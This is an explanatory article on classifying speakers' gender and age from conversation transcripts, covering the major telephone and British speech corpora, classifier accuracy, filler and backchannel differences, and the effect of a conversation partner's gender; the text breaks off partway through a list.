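# Inferring a speaker's gender and age from conversation transcripts: accuracy, limits and privacy

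## What does it mean to infer gender and age from a transcript?

Inferring gender and age from a transcript means guessing them from the written record of a conversation, without hearing the speaker's voice. The transcript shows who said what, and sometimes marks laughter, pauses and overlapping talk. The guess is a label, either "female" or "male" for gender, or an age group for age. Researchers count a guess as correct when it matches the gender or age on file for that speaker, so the meaning of an accuracy figure depends on who filled in that record and how.

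In *Modeling Latent Biographic Attributes in Conversational Genres*, Garera and Yarowsky (2009) worked from the text alone: which words people choose, how often they say "um", how long they talk, and how much of the conversation they take up. They set aside easier ways to learn a speaker's gender, such as a profile that states it, a phone number or user name that points to it, or the pitch of the voice. The text may still reveal age or gender directly, as when callers say "I'm forty" or introduce themselves as Mike, and Garera and Yarowsky kept such phrases as evidence like any other.

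Researchers built the early systems for practical purposes. Boulis and Ostendorf (2005), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Lexical Differences Between Genders in Telephone Conversations*, hoped that a better account of how women and men talk would help engineers train language models, which speech recognisers use to estimate which words are likely to follow one another. Garera and Yarowsky added call routing, user authentication and profiling people on social networks such as Facebook as possible uses. Liesenfeld, Parti and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting gender and age categories in English conversations*, had in mind voice technology and user modelling, which would let a dialogue system adapt to its user. More recent work on large language models treats the same ability as a privacy risk. Speakers' wording can still reveal something about them after someone has removed the names from a transcript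 and deleted the recording, believing that this makes the speakers anonymous.

Predictions of gender and age can draw on very different amounts of talk. A turn is what one speaker says before another takes over, and single-turn prediction uses just one, which may be only "mhm". A conversation side is everything one speaker says in one conversation. Whole-speaker prediction uses all the available talk from one person.

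### What the transcriber writes down

Transcribers differ in how much of a conversation they preserve. The invented exchange below appears twice, once as a detailed transcript and once as a transcriber might clean it up for easy reading.

| Line | Speaker | Detailed transcript | Cleaned transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jo | so did you [short pause] did you get the tick- the tickets? | So did you get the tickets? |
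| 2 | Sam | erm yeah [laughs] my wife got them | Yeah, my wife got them. |
| 3 | Jo | [overlapping] mhm | (nothing) |
| 4 | Sam | she was uh up at six for it | She was up at six for it. |

Sam's "erm" and "uh" are fillers, sounds that speakers use to keep their turn while they plan what to say. Jo's "mhm" is a backchannel, a short response that a listener gives without trying to take the turn. The cleaned version omits both, along with the pause, the laugh, the overlap and the cut-off word "tick-". In the detailed version, Sam has two turns, of six and eight words. With line 3 removed, they look like a single turn of twelve words. Cleaning therefore distorts turn-taking features, the measures of how people share and time their talk, even where it keeps nearly all the vocabulary, including the phrase "my wife".

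Even a detailed transcript depends on how the transcriber hears and spells words. The transcribers of one British collection had to choose between "isn't it", "ain't it" and "innit" each time they heard the phrase. There were more than a dozen of them, and in *The Spoken BNC2014*, Love, Dembry and colleagues (2017) say it is very unlikely that they chose consistently. A program's count of "innit" therefore reflects the transcribers' decisions as well as the speakers' habits.

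### From counts to a label

A classifier is a program that assigns labels after training on examples whose labels are already known. It works on numbers, so researchers first turn the transcript into counts, which they call features. Lexical features are counts of words and of n-grams, which are sequences of *n* words in a row, such as the two-word sequence "my wife". Boulis and Ostendorf kept the 20,513 words and 306,779 two-word sequences that occurred at least five times in their telephone transcripts. Half of their conversation sides had 954 words or fewer, so nearly all of these counts are zero for any one speaker. Turn-taking features, such as average turn length, add a few more numbers.

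Training gives each feature a weight. In logistic regression, the simplest of the common methods, the program multiplies each count by its weight, adds up the results (plus a constant) to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Suppose that positive weights point towards "male", the constant is zero, and the weights, invented for this example, are 1.2 for "my wife", 0.2 for "uh" and −0.5 for a laugh. Sam produced each of the three once, so the score is 0.9 and the probability of "male" is 0.71. The program assigns the label "male" because this probability is above one half. "My wife" would also add 1.2 to the score of a woman who said it once. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the known labels of the training speakers as probable as possible.

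Boulis and Ostendorf, and later Garera and Yarowsky, used a support vector machine. In its basic form, this method also multiplies counts by weights and adds up the results, but it picks the weights that leave the widest gap between the two groups of training examples.

With 300,000 features, either method can fit the quirks of its training speakers and fail on everyone else. Researchers therefore measure accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, on held-out speakers, whose talk was not used to set the weights. Boulis and Ostendorf trained on 8,899 speakers and tested on 2,000 others. If the same people had appeared in both groups, a flaw called speaker overlap, the test would partly have measured how well the program recognises individuals. Boulis and Ostendorf also gave both genders the same share of conversation sides on every topic, because if men had discussed baseball more often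 than women, a program could have scored well by detecting baseball.

When there are only a few dozen speakers, holding some out for testing removes scarce training data, and the result depends heavily on which speakers are held out. Researchers usually address this with cross-validation. They divide the speakers into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat this until each part has been the test set once, and average the ten accuracies.

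These figures mean little without a baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. With equal numbers of women and men, the baseline is 50%. In Garera and Yarowsky's age test, 62.6% of the conversation sides came from people aged 40 or under, so always answering "40 or under" would have been right about 63% of the time.

An accuracy of 80% is a larger improvement over a 50% baseline than over a 63% one. With a 50% baseline, guessing makes 50 errors in every 100 cases, and a classifier with 80% accuracy removes 30 of them, or 60%. With a 63% baseline, it removes 17 of 37 errors, or 46%. If the classifier gets everyone in the larger group right in that unbalanced sample, it gets only 17 of the 37 people in the smaller group right, which is worse than a coin toss. In a balanced sample, the worst case for either group is 30 out of 50.

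### Three collections of talk

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from three corpora, or collections of transcribed speech for research. Texas Instruments recorded the oldest, Switchboard, in 1990 and 1991 with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (Godfrey and Holliman, 1993) contains about 2,400 telephone conversations among 543 speakers, 302 male and 241 female. A computer took a call from one volunteer, rang another, gave both a topic and recorded each speaker on a separate channel. No two people talked to each other more than once.

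The volunteers were not representative of the United States population. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *SWITCHBOARD* manual lists 485 of 542 callers at college level or above, and only 13 in the oldest age bracket, 60 to 69. Callers supplied their own age and sex, which the database stores as a year of birth and the word MALE or FEMALE. The transcripts mark fillers, laughter, cut-off words and overlaps.

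Fisher is much larger. The Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which produces and distributes language data, collected it about a decade later, mostly in 2003. *Fisher English Training Speech Part 1 Transcripts* (Cieri, Graff and colleagues, 2004) gives totals of 11,699 conversations, 6,813 female participants and 5,104 male participants. An automated operator paired people who typically did not know each other for calls of up to ten minutes on a topic that changed daily. Cieri, Miller and Walker (2004), in *The Fisher Corpus*, wanted many voices and a broad vocabulary, and accepted that strangers talking about a set subject would be more formal. They also accepted rougher transcripts. Their transcribers spent about six hours on each hour of speech, compared with around twenty hours per channel for careful transcription, and made no special effort to punctuate.

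Fisher's age and sex labels come from an enrolment form that people filled in and from staff who later listened to extracts from every call. The staff noted the sex they heard and an approximate age (young adult, adult or senior). This second check was necessary because the system did not require the people it rang to prove who they were. The documentation, the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Fisher English Training Transcript Data, Part 1* (2004), describes a 54-year-old woman with two calls under her number, one of them in a man's voice.

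The speakers in the Spoken BNC2014 mostly know each other. Between 2012 and 2016, British volunteers used their smartphones to record everyday conversations with family and friends, and were paid £18 per usable hour. The corpus contains 11.5 million words from 668 speakers in 1,251 recordings. Each speaker gave their own age and gender. The form had an empty box for gender, and Love and colleagues note that everyone wrote either "female" or "male".

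Speakers are harder to identify in this corpus than in telephone calls, where each speaker has a separate channel, because the transcribers had to tell voices apart in recordings made with a single phone. Love and colleagues estimate an average inaccuracy of 40% in speaker identification for recordings with four or more speakers, which make up nearly a quarter of the total. They advise anyone who needs reliable attribution to exclude those recordings. This is a serious problem for a classifier, since a turn attributed to the wrong person may also be labelled with the wrong gender or age.

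All three corpora record gender as one of two values. The forms for Switchboard and Fisher asked for "sex", which later papers call gender. Many people object to sorting speakers into two categories, and Liesenfeld and colleagues warn at the start of their paper that the practice risks promoting a biased view.

### The design of the 2020 study

Liesenfeld and colleagues used the Spoken BNC2014 for both tasks. Their gender sample has 365 female and 305 male speakers, and the total of 670 is two more than Love and colleagues count in the whole corpus. For age, they compared 49 speakers aged up to 18 with 56 aged 70 or over, dropping everyone in between to sharpen the contrast. They acknowledge that this left them with a small sample. It also limited the question to telling the youngest speakers from the oldest, which is presumably much easier than telling a 35-year-old from a 50-year-old.

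Before counting words, they removed stopwords, the very common words such as "the" and "my" that programs for sorting texts by topic usually discard. This step is debatable when the task is to infer gender and age. Garera and Yarowsky kept stopwords because sociolinguists had already linked pronouns and determiners to gender and age, and Boulis and Ostendorf suspected that common words might contribute most to the distinction. In Sam's line about the tickets, removing "my" leaves "wife" but loses the phrase "my wife".

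The study compares a set of features containing only words and short phrases with one that also includes laughter, short pauses, cut-off words, overlaps and small vocal sounds. The researchers sorted the vocal sounds into five groups by form, with "mm" and "mhm" in one group, for example, and "er", "erm" and "um" in another. They used form because the corpus does not record what purpose a particular "mm" served in the conversation.

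For the whole-speaker test, they pooled everything each person said, removed people who said very little, and cut the groups to equal size, leaving 305 speakers of each gender and around 50 of each age group, for a baseline of 50%. Their results table labels this test "per conversation", but their text describes a prediction from all of a speaker's utterances. The classifier was logistic regression. They mention both an even split into training and test data and ten-fold cross-validation, but do not explain how the two relate.

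The single-turn test used around a million turns for gender and 200,000 for age, again in equal groups, with nine-tenths for training and one-tenth for testing. The paper describes dividing the data by turn and does not mention keeping each speaker's turns in the same set. The researchers also ran both tests with BERT, a language model that Google had trained on large amounts of text. They adapted it to the task and gave it only the words.

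They considered two further controls and used neither. One was to balance the data across conversations between women, conversations between men and mixed-gender conversations, which would have left too little data. The other was to split the data in a way that controlled for the language of a particular conversation. Without this control, when two relatives discuss a birthday with each other, one speaker's words can end up in the training set and the other's in the test set.

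## Which words, filler sounds and turn-taking habits differ between groups?

In American telephone calls, words for a spouse separate women from men most sharply. Boulis and Ostendorf ranked the vocabulary of the Fisher corpus by how unevenly the two genders used each word, and "husband" came first for women. The men's top ten included "wife", "wife's", "dude", "bass", three swear words and the names Matt, Steve and Ben. Among the 2,000 most distinctive words for each gender, the men's list had many more swear words, and the women's had many words for relatives, such as "grandson", "kids" and "mother".

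Their measure compares the gender split among the uses of a word *w* with the split in the whole collection:

KL(*w*) = Σ *p*(*c*|*w*) log( *p*(*c*|*w*) / *p*(*c*) )

The sum runs over the two genders *c*, where *p*(*c*) is a gender's share of the data and *p*(*c*|*w*) is its share of the uses of *w*. If women and men each supply half of the data, a word with a 60–40 split scores 0.03 (with logarithms to base 2), and a word with a 90–10 split scores 0.53. The score doesn't depend on how common a word is, so a rare but lopsided word can outrank a common one. "Refunding" is third on the women's list, just behind "husband's", perhaps because a few callers talked at length about coupons and refunds.

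### Self-disclosure, topic and style

A word can suggest a speaker's gender or age because it reveals a fact about the speaker, reflects the topic, or is part of how the speaker talks. Researchers' word lists mix these three kinds of clue, although each kind fails in different circumstances.

"My wife" and "my husband" are self-disclosure, and they had some of the largest weights in Garera and Yarowsky's gender classifier, in both Switchboard and Fisher. They don't help classify speakers who are single or never mention a spouse, and how well they indicate gender depends on who can marry whom. Most of the Fisher calls date from 2003, the year before Massachusetts became the first American state to marry same-sex couples. The first names that callers gave are also self-disclosure. They made up over half of the thirty words most associated with men in Boulis and Ostendorf's ranking, and nearly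 a quarter of the thirty most associated with women. For age, Garera and Yarowsky's classifier divided speakers at 40, relying on "I'm forty" and "I'm fifty" for the older group and "I'm twenty" and "I'm thirty" for the younger. Older callers also talked about "my daughter" and younger ones about "my mom".

Topic explains much of the contrast between men's and women's vocabulary in the Spoken BNC2014, where speakers chose what to discuss. Liesenfeld and colleagues list "football", "game", "cards" and "quid" (slang for pounds) as typical of men, and "baby", "birthday", "cake", "hair" and "weekend" as typical of women. Words like these depend on the occasion, so a woman recorded during a card game will say "cards" too.

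Giving both genders the same mix of topics, as Boulis and Ostendorf did, removes only part of this effect, because two people can take the same assigned topic in different directions. "Coupons" and "crafts" were still among the women's top ten words. Boulis and Ostendorf also tested how closely their gender words were tied to topic, by using the 5,000 words most informative about gender to guess which of 40 topics a conversation was about. The guesses were right 78.5% of the time, slightly more often than with 5,000 words picked at random (75.0%) and much less often than with the 5,000 best topic words (87.7%).

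Style is how people speak, apart from the subject and the facts they mention. In the British data, men used "mate", "innit" and "ain't" more than women did, while women used "my God" and "blah" more. In Fisher, women used "oh", "so" and "because" more, and men used "hey", "basically" and "all right" more. The strongest cue that a caller was over 40 was "well", while "like", "cool" and "wow" suggested a younger caller.

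"Like" and "cool" also mark younger speakers in Britain. *Detecting Age-Related Linguistic Patterns in Dialogue* (Jansen, Sinclair and colleagues, 2022) compared 33,641 turns by people aged 19 to 29 with the same number by people aged 50 or over, using the Spoken BNC2014. All the turns came from conversations between two people in the same age group. "Yes", "you know" and "wonderful" were more typical of the older speakers. The distinguishing words also included "shed", "building" and "Chinese", which look like the subjects of particular conversations, and "uni" among younger speakers, which reflects a stage of life.

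Some words indicate different traits in different collections. In Fisher, a collection of phone calls between strangers, swearing was a sign that the speaker was a man, especially one talking to another man. In conversations between British friends and relatives, Liesenfeld and colleagues found that it was a sign of a young speaker, as did Jansen and colleagues.

### "Um", "uh" and "mhm"

Men say "uh" more often than women do in several large collections of English. The linguist Mark Liberman counted "uh" and "um" for 11,972 speakers in the Fisher corpus in *More on UM and UH* (2014), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. "Uh" made up 1.19% of men's words and 0.47% of women's. Women said "um" slightly more often, at 0.99% of their words compared with 0.81% for men.

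He then split the speakers by age. The last column below adds his two percentages together.

| Fisher speakers | "um" | "uh" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 28 | 0.90% | 0.85% | 1.75% |
| Men 28–40 | 0.87% | 0.93% | 1.80% |
| Men over 40 | 0.77% | 1.36% | 2.13% |
| Women under 28 | 1.08% | 0.28% | 1.36% |
| Women 28–40 | 1.05% | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| Women over 40 | 1.01% | 0.58% | 1.59% |

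"Uh" is more common among men and older people, while "um" is more common among women and becomes slightly rarer with age. The last column adds the two together, and because "uh" varies so much more, the total makes fillers in general look typical of men and older people.

Liesenfeld and colleagues counted "um", "er" and "erm" together and found them most frequent among speakers aged 70 or over, with the youngest speakers at 64% of that rate. Jansen and colleagues counted each form separately in the same corpus, and "um" was the strongest of all their cues for ages 19 to 29. Counting the forms together may not explain the whole disagreement, because the two studies also divided speakers into different age groups. British writers generally use "er" and "erm" for what Americans write as "uh" and "um", yet the Spoken BNC2014 contains both "um" and "erm", and Jansen and colleagues found "so erm"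 typical of people over 50. Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether younger speakers make a different sound or the transcribers spelled the same sound in two ways.

Sociolinguists have studied the choice between "um" and "uh" more closely than almost any other signal on these lists. Acton (2011), in *On Gender Differences in the Distribution of um and uh*, compared Switchboard with a newer set of recorded speed dates and found that women favoured "um" over "uh" more than men did in both. Wieling, Grieve and colleagues (2016), in *Variation and change in the use of hesitation markers in Germanic languages*, extended the comparison to nine collections of speech in English, Dutch, German, Norwegian, Danish and Faroese. They modelled the odds that a filler would be the "um" form rather than the "uh" form, allowing for differences between individual speakers. In all nine collections, women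 favoured the "um" form more than men did, and younger speakers favoured it more than older ones, although the age difference was not statistically significant in the smallest English collection (64 speakers).

The gender difference varied widely in size. Wieling and colleagues' estimates imply that a woman's odds of choosing "um" were about 3.9 times a man's in the American Fisher recordings, 1.6 times in British recordings from 1993 and 1.3 times in Norwegian. A classifier that learned the American figure would give "um" too much weight in British speech.

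They interpret the age pattern as a language change in progress, with women ahead of men. Most people form their speech habits when young and largely keep them, so older speakers preserve the usage of earlier decades. Interviews recorded in Philadelphia between 1973 and 2013 support this interpretation. The share of "um" rose over that period, and a speaker's year of birth predicted the choice much better than their age when interviewed. "Um" is therefore a sign of a recent birth year, and it will stop indicating youth as these speakers age. A Fisher caller who was 25 in 2003 is now in her late forties and probably still says "um".

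Not every dataset shows women saying "um" more often than men. Wieling and colleagues also describe recordings of 263 Americans who wore a recorder for two or three days. The women used "uh" less than the men, but there was no reliable gender difference in "um". The evidence is better that men say "uh" more, and that women prefer "um" when they use a filler, than that women say "um" more often overall.

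Unlike "uh", backchannels are more typical of women. "Mhm" or "uh-huh" indicated a female speaker in both American collections, and in the Spoken BNC2014 men used the group of sounds that includes "mm" and "mhm" at 68% of the women's rate. Boulis and Ostendorf connected this with a well-known theory that men dominate conversations, using fillers to hold on to their turn while women respond with encouragement. The sounds are weak evidence for that theory, because the difference disappears when researchers code what speakers are doing instead of which sound they make. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Gender Variations in Adults' Language Use* (Leaper and Ayres, 2007) combined 26 samples that measured how often people acknowledged what the other person had said, and found no difference between women and men. Men may acknowledge with other words, such as "yeah" and "yep", which both indicated a male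 speaker in Switchboard.

### Laughter, pauses, overlaps and cut-off words

Liesenfeld and colleagues report how often each of four groups laughed, paused, overlapped with another speaker or broke off a word. They give each rate as a percentage of the highest group's rate. The last column below shows that highest rate, calculated from their totals.

| Feature | Women | Men | 70 and over | Up to 18 | Highest rate |
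|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter | 72.5% | 59.1% | 58.6% | 100% | 13 per 1,000 words |
| Short pauses (1–5 seconds) | 100% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 76.6% | 23 per 1,000 words |
| Cut-off words | 80% | 89% | 100% | 91% | 8 per 1,000 words |
| Overlaps | 87% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 24 per 100 turns |

The widest gap is in how often the youngest and oldest speakers laugh. Women and men are fairly close on all four features. The paper's abstract highlights cut-off words as a mark of old speakers, but the youngest group produced them at 91% of the old speakers' rate. Each age group is so small that a few hesitant speakers could produce a gap of that size.

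The researchers also found that women took more turns than men, about 743,000 against 479,000. This is weak evidence about conversational habits, because the sample has more women than men and people who took part in more recordings had more turns. Women's turns were also slightly longer, averaging 9.4 words against 9.0 for men.

Men had a higher type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, at 0.011 against 0.0073 for women. Multiplying each ratio by the total number of words shows that women used more different words overall, about 48,700 against 44,900. Their ratio is lower partly because they said more words in total, 6.7 million against 4.1 million, and the ratio falls as people keep talking and repeat words they have already used. The higher ratio therefore doesn't by itself show that men have a more varied vocabulary.

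The age groups in the same study show how strongly text length affects the ratio of different words to total words. Both age groups have a ratio of about 0.023, at least twice that of either gender, because each produced fewer than 800,000 words. The women produced nine times as much text as the oldest speakers but used only 2.9 times as many different words, so the number of different words grew roughly with the square root of text length. If that pattern holds, a sample of the women's talk as long as the men's would contain about 38,100 different words and have a ratio of 0.0093. On this rough estimate, text length explains about half of the gender gap. The rest could be a real difference, a wider range of topics among the men, or partly rounding. Comparing samples of equal length would remove the effect of length.

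### Do women and men have different conversational styles?

In the 1970s the linguist Robin Lakoff argued, largely from her own speech and that of people she knew, that women talk more tentatively than men because society gives them a weaker position. She thought they hedge with phrases such as "sort of" and add questions such as "isn't it?" to their statements. In Deborah Tannen's later account, which Macmillan's *Gender and Language* summarises for students, women mostly use conversation to build closeness, while men experience it more as a contest for control and independence.

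Researchers can measure such claims with meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. They express a difference as *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary within a group. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Leaper and Ayres examined talkativeness, affiliative speech (such as support and agreement) and assertive speech (such as giving directions or information). *Meta-Analyses of Gender Effects on Conversational Interruption* (Anderson and Leaper, 1998) combined 43 studies of interruption. *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) tested Lakoff's claim.

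Most studies of talkativeness cover a few minutes in a laboratory. In *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* (2025), Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues measured it over whole days. Their 2,197 participants, in four countries, wore a device that recorded short audio clips at intervals from morning to night. Transcribers counted the wearer's words, and the researchers scaled the count up to a full day. For example, an average of eight words per 30-second clip works out to 960 an hour, or 16,320 in a 17-hour waking day.

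| Behaviour | Who does it more on average | *d* | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, all measures combined | Men | 0.14 | Leaper and Ayres |
| Total words in a conversation | Neither | 0.01 | Leaper and Ayres |
| Words per day | Women | 0.13 | Tidwell and colleagues |
| Interrupting, all kinds | Men | 0.15 | Anderson and Leaper |
| Intrusive interrupting | Men | 0.33 | Anderson and Leaper |
| Affiliative speech | Women | 0.12 | Leaper and Ayres |
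| Assertive speech | Men | 0.09 | Leaper and Ayres |
| Tentative language | Women | 0.23 | Leaper and Robnett |

Lakoff and Tannen were right about the direction of most of these differences, but the differences are small. There is less support for the idea that women talk far more than men. A popular book of the 2000s put the daily totals at 20,000 words for women and 7,000 for men. Tidwell and colleagues found averages of 13,349 and 11,950, and estimated a gap of 1,073 words after allowing for differences between their 22 samples. They had decided in advance to treat any gap under 1,000 words as practically no difference, but the uncertainty around their estimate ran from 316 to 1,824, so the true gap could be on either side of that threshold. The gap was clearest between the ages of 25 and 64, when women spoke an estimated 3,275 more words a day (*d* = 0.32). Among older adults, the estimate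 was higher for men.

Circumstances can change the size of a difference or reverse it. In Leaper and Ayres's data, men talked more than women when the subject was impersonal (*d* = 0.79), and women talked more with classmates (*d* = 0.54), though only three samples covered classmates. The direction also depends on the measure, since men produced longer utterances (*d* = 0.37) but women took more turns (*d* = 0.40, from four samples). In the Spoken BNC2014, however, women's turns were slightly longer. This may be because Leaper and Ayres drew mostly on strangers in laboratories, while the British speakers were mostly at ease with people they knew.

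Tentative language depends on the subject too. UC Davis's *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?* describes a study in which the communication researcher Nicholas Palomares found women more tentative on some topics and men on others. Garera and Yarowsky's Switchboard classifier counted the hedges "sort of" and "I guess" towards "male", which does not fit the theory that women speak more tentatively.

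Interruptions are especially hard to identify from a transcript. The Spoken BNC2014 marks overlapping speech the same way whether a listener murmurs "mhm" during a story or talks over the storyteller until they stop. Women overlapped slightly more often than men in that corpus, but men could still make more of the intrusive interruptions that Anderson and Leaper describe.

### Why an average says little about one person

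A difference between averages can be quite certain and still be almost useless for guessing about an individual. If the number of words spoken per day follows a bell curve for each sex, a *d* of 0.13 puts the women's average about 1,100 words above the men's, but the middle two-thirds of each group spans roughly 16,500 words. The two curves would share about 95% of their area.

If someone speaks 20,000 words a day, "woman" is a slightly better guess than "man", because the women's curve is a little higher at that point. Applying the best possible cut-off to everyone would give the right answer about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The gap between women and men is larger between the ages of 25 and 64, but even that would raise the figure only to 56%. Real totals are more spread out than a bell curve suggests, since Tidwell and colleagues' participants ranged from under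 100 words a day to over 120,000.

Telephone calls show the same thing without any assumption about the shape of the curves. *Sex doesn't matter* (Liberman, Language Log, 2005) examined Fisher conversations between a woman and a man. The men talked for about 6% longer on average, but the man talked longer in only 931 of 1,694 conversations (55%). The gender difference in "um" and "uh" is much larger, but it also has many exceptions. Among Fisher speakers who used at least ten fillers, "um" made up 79% of the median woman's fillers and 50% of the median man's, so half of the men used "um" at least as often as "uh". In *uh more on mysterious case of uh and um* (2012), Cheshire summarizes Acton's work and notes that he would not expect all women or all men to follow the pattern, and that the exceptions may be just as informative.

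Weak signals become useful when a classifier combines many of them. If 25 independent signals each have a *d* of 0.2, their combined *d* is 0.2 × √25 = 1.0, enough for the classifier to guess correctly 69% of the time. With 100 such signals, it would be correct 84% of the time. Real signals are correlated, since someone who talks about football is also likely to say "game", so each additional word contributes less than in this calculation.

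## How accurately does everything a speaker says reveal gender?

People can often tell a speaker's gender from a transcript. *A Pilot Study on Gender Differences in Conversational Speech* (Singh, 2001) describes research from 1995 in which readers usually guessed correctly but relied heavily on context, such as an assumption that men talk more about technical subjects. Singh tested whether statistics could be used to identify gender without considering the subject matter.

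Singh recorded 17 women and 13 men, all over 50, talking about their hobbies and experiences, and kept 1,000 to 1,200 words from each. Singh then calculated eight measures of each person's speech, including the rates of nouns, pronouns, adjectives and verbs, phrase length and variety of vocabulary. A formula fitted to these measures correctly identified the gender of 27 of the 30 people (90%).

That figure is too high, because Singh had fitted the formula to the same 30 people. In a fairer test, called leave-one-out cross-validation, Singh classified each person using a formula fitted to the other 29. This gave 22 correct answers out of 30, which Singh reports as 74%. Answering "female" every time would have given 17 (57%). With so few people, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 56% and 86%, and the lower end is no better than the baseline.

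The type-token ratio was higher for men in the Spoken BNC2014, but it hardly differed between women and men in Singh's samples, which were all about the same length. Differences in text length may therefore explain more of the gap in the British data than the rough estimate of half.

### Thousands of telephone callers

Boulis and Ostendorf had nearly 11,000 speakers from the Fisher corpus instead of 30, and they counted the words themselves. Their support vector machine labelled 88.6% of conversation sides correctly from single words and 92.5% from two-word sequences. Three other methods scored 86.5% to 90.3% on the same sequences, so the result doesn't depend on one algorithm. Women produced 58.5% of the 3,738 test sides, so always answering "female" would have caused 1,553 errors. The support vector machine made about 280 with two-word sequences, or 82% fewer.

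Boulis and Ostendorf guarded against two biases that could have inflated the 92.5% accuracy. Random assignment had left the topics uneven between women and men, so they balanced the topics to address topic bias. They also kept the test speakers out of the training data to address speaker bias.

They left in self-disclosure, such as first names and "my husband". Their test is therefore suited to measuring how much an ordinary transcript reveals, but not how differently women and men speak. Neither they nor Garera and Yarowsky reran the test without names and words for spouses, so it is unclear how much of the 92.5% depends on those words.

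Boulis and Ostendorf tested how widely the signal is spread across the vocabulary. With only the most informative 3% of single words, about 600, accuracy was still 86% or 87%, depending on how they ranked the words. With the 15,000 least informative words, which leaves out the best 5,500 or so, it was 66.4%. With the 5,000 least informative, it was no better than chance. Most of the signal therefore comes from a few hundred words, with names and family terms prominent among them, but thousands of other words each add a little.

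These differences did not help with speech recognition, which was part of the original purpose. A language model trained on everyone's calls predicted each gender's words slightly better than one trained on that gender's calls alone, because the extra training data helped more than matching the gender.

Garera and Yarowsky rebuilt the system four years later. It reached 90.8% on 2,008 Fisher conversation sides and 90.2% on 808 Switchboard sides, against baselines of 57.5% and 51.6%. They could not recover the original split between training and test speakers, which may explain why their Fisher result was slightly lower than the original. They also tried Gender Genie, a popular website that took its word weights from research on formal writing. It scored 55.6% on Fisher, below the baseline, so those weights did not help with telephone conversations.

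### The partner effect

Accuracy depends heavily on who is at the other end of the line.

| Test | Corpus | Same-gender calls | Mixed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulis and Ostendorf, a separate classifier for each kind of call | Fisher | 99.5% | 78.9% |
| Garera and Yarowsky, one classifier for all calls | Fisher | 94.0% | 84.1% |
| Garera and Yarowsky, one classifier for all calls | Switchboard | 93.2% | 86.8% |

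Boulis and Ostendorf trained one program to distinguish women talking to women from men talking to men, and another to distinguish women from men in mixed calls. Each program used the transcript of one side of the call. The first misclassified only 13 of 2,558 sides, but using it requires knowing beforehand that both speakers have the same gender, and anyone who knows that will usually know which gender it is. Garera and Yarowsky's figures are closer to what an outsider could achieve, because their classifier did not depend on knowing whether the speakers had the same gender.

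The share of same-gender calls in a test set therefore affects the overall accuracy reported. About 68% of Boulis and Ostendorf's test sides came from same-gender calls. Garera and Yarowsky's accuracy on Fisher would have been about 89% instead of 90.8% if the test had contained equal numbers of same-gender and mixed-gender calls, and 84% if it had contained only mixed-gender calls.

In Language Log's *Sexual accommodation* (2011), Mark Liberman counted words in 3,143 Fisher calls between men, 4,736 between women and 3,820 between a man and a woman.

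| Uses per million words | Men to men | Men to women | Women to men | Women to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shit" | 135 | 37 | 25 | 11 |
| "daughter" | 60 | 107 | 190 | 326 |
| "my" | 4,435 | 4,899 | 5,839 | 6,763 |
| Laughter | 6,616 | 7,002 | 10,048 | 11,075 |

In each row, women and men are further apart when they talk to their own gender. The same was true of 22 of the 23 pronouns that Liberman examined. Linguists call adjusting one's speech to the other speaker accommodation. Liberman doubts that callers were copying each other's words in such short conversations, and thinks it more likely that they approached the assigned topic differently. Names may add to the effect in the classifiers, because a man talking to a woman may say both "I'm Steve" and "nice to meet you, Linda", which gives conflicting evidence about his gender.

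The number of words people spoke varied little with their own gender or their partner's. In his earlier post on Language Log, Liberman found that women averaged 907 words per call with other women and 872 with men. Men averaged 940 with other men and 934 with women.

### Guessing the gender of the person who is listening

If people talk differently to women and to men, one side of a call should contain some information about the other person's gender. Boulis and Ostendorf gave a program one side's transcript and asked it to choose among four answers: a woman talking to a woman, a woman to a man, a man to a woman, or a man to a man. It got the listener's gender right 68.5% of the time. Always guessing that the listener was a woman would have been right 57.8% of the time, so Boulis and Ostendorf concluded that speakers adapt to their partners.

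Their own table of results undermines that argument. Because 68% of the sides came from same-gender calls, a program can do well by guessing that the listener has the same gender as the speaker. The counts in the table show that if the program had ignored every sign of the listener and repeated its guess about the speaker, it would have correctly identified the gender of 2,654 of 3,738 listeners, or 71%, which is better than the 68.5% it achieved.

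A second test avoids this problem by holding the speaker's gender constant. Boulis and Ostendorf trained one program to tell women talking to women from women talking to men, and another to do the same for male speakers. The programs were right 59.7% and 59.8% of the time, significantly better than chance. This is good evidence that the partner effect exists and is about equally strong in women and men. It also shows that a single transcript is a poor guide to the listener's gender.

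Bórquez, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *Recipient Profiling*, reported much higher accuracy on Switchboard. They joined each speaker's turns into stretches of up to 1,000 characters and trained three existing language models, including BERT, to predict the listener's gender. The models were right 75% to 77% of the time, against 50% by chance. The researchers kept the test listeners out of the training data, but not the speakers, and did not hold the speaker's gender constant. The same shortcut could therefore have helped, though less than in Fisher. Garera and Yarowsky's accuracies imply that only about 53% of their Switchboard test sides came from same-gender calls, so something else must explain most of the gap between 60% and 76%. When Bórquez and colleagues trained a model on one collection and tested it on another, such as film dialogue or questions to tennis players, accuracy was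 mostly between 51% and 58%.

### Using the partner to classify the speaker

Garera and Yarowsky tried to exploit the partner effect. They first measured how much accuracy would improve if a program were given whether each call was same-gender or mixed. The program classified both speakers, and when its label for the partner was more certain, it inferred the speaker's gender from that label and the call type. Accuracy on Fisher rose from 90.8% to 96.5%.

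In practice the program would have to work out the type of call for itself. A classifier trained to do so was right 68% of the time, which is almost worthless, since always answering "same gender" would have been right about as often. Garera and Yarowsky blamed the way the task lumps together calls between two men and calls between two women, which have little in common. Their working version, the partner model, keeps them apart. It feeds four scores into a final support vector machine:

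- how much the whole conversation, both sides included, resembles one between two men;
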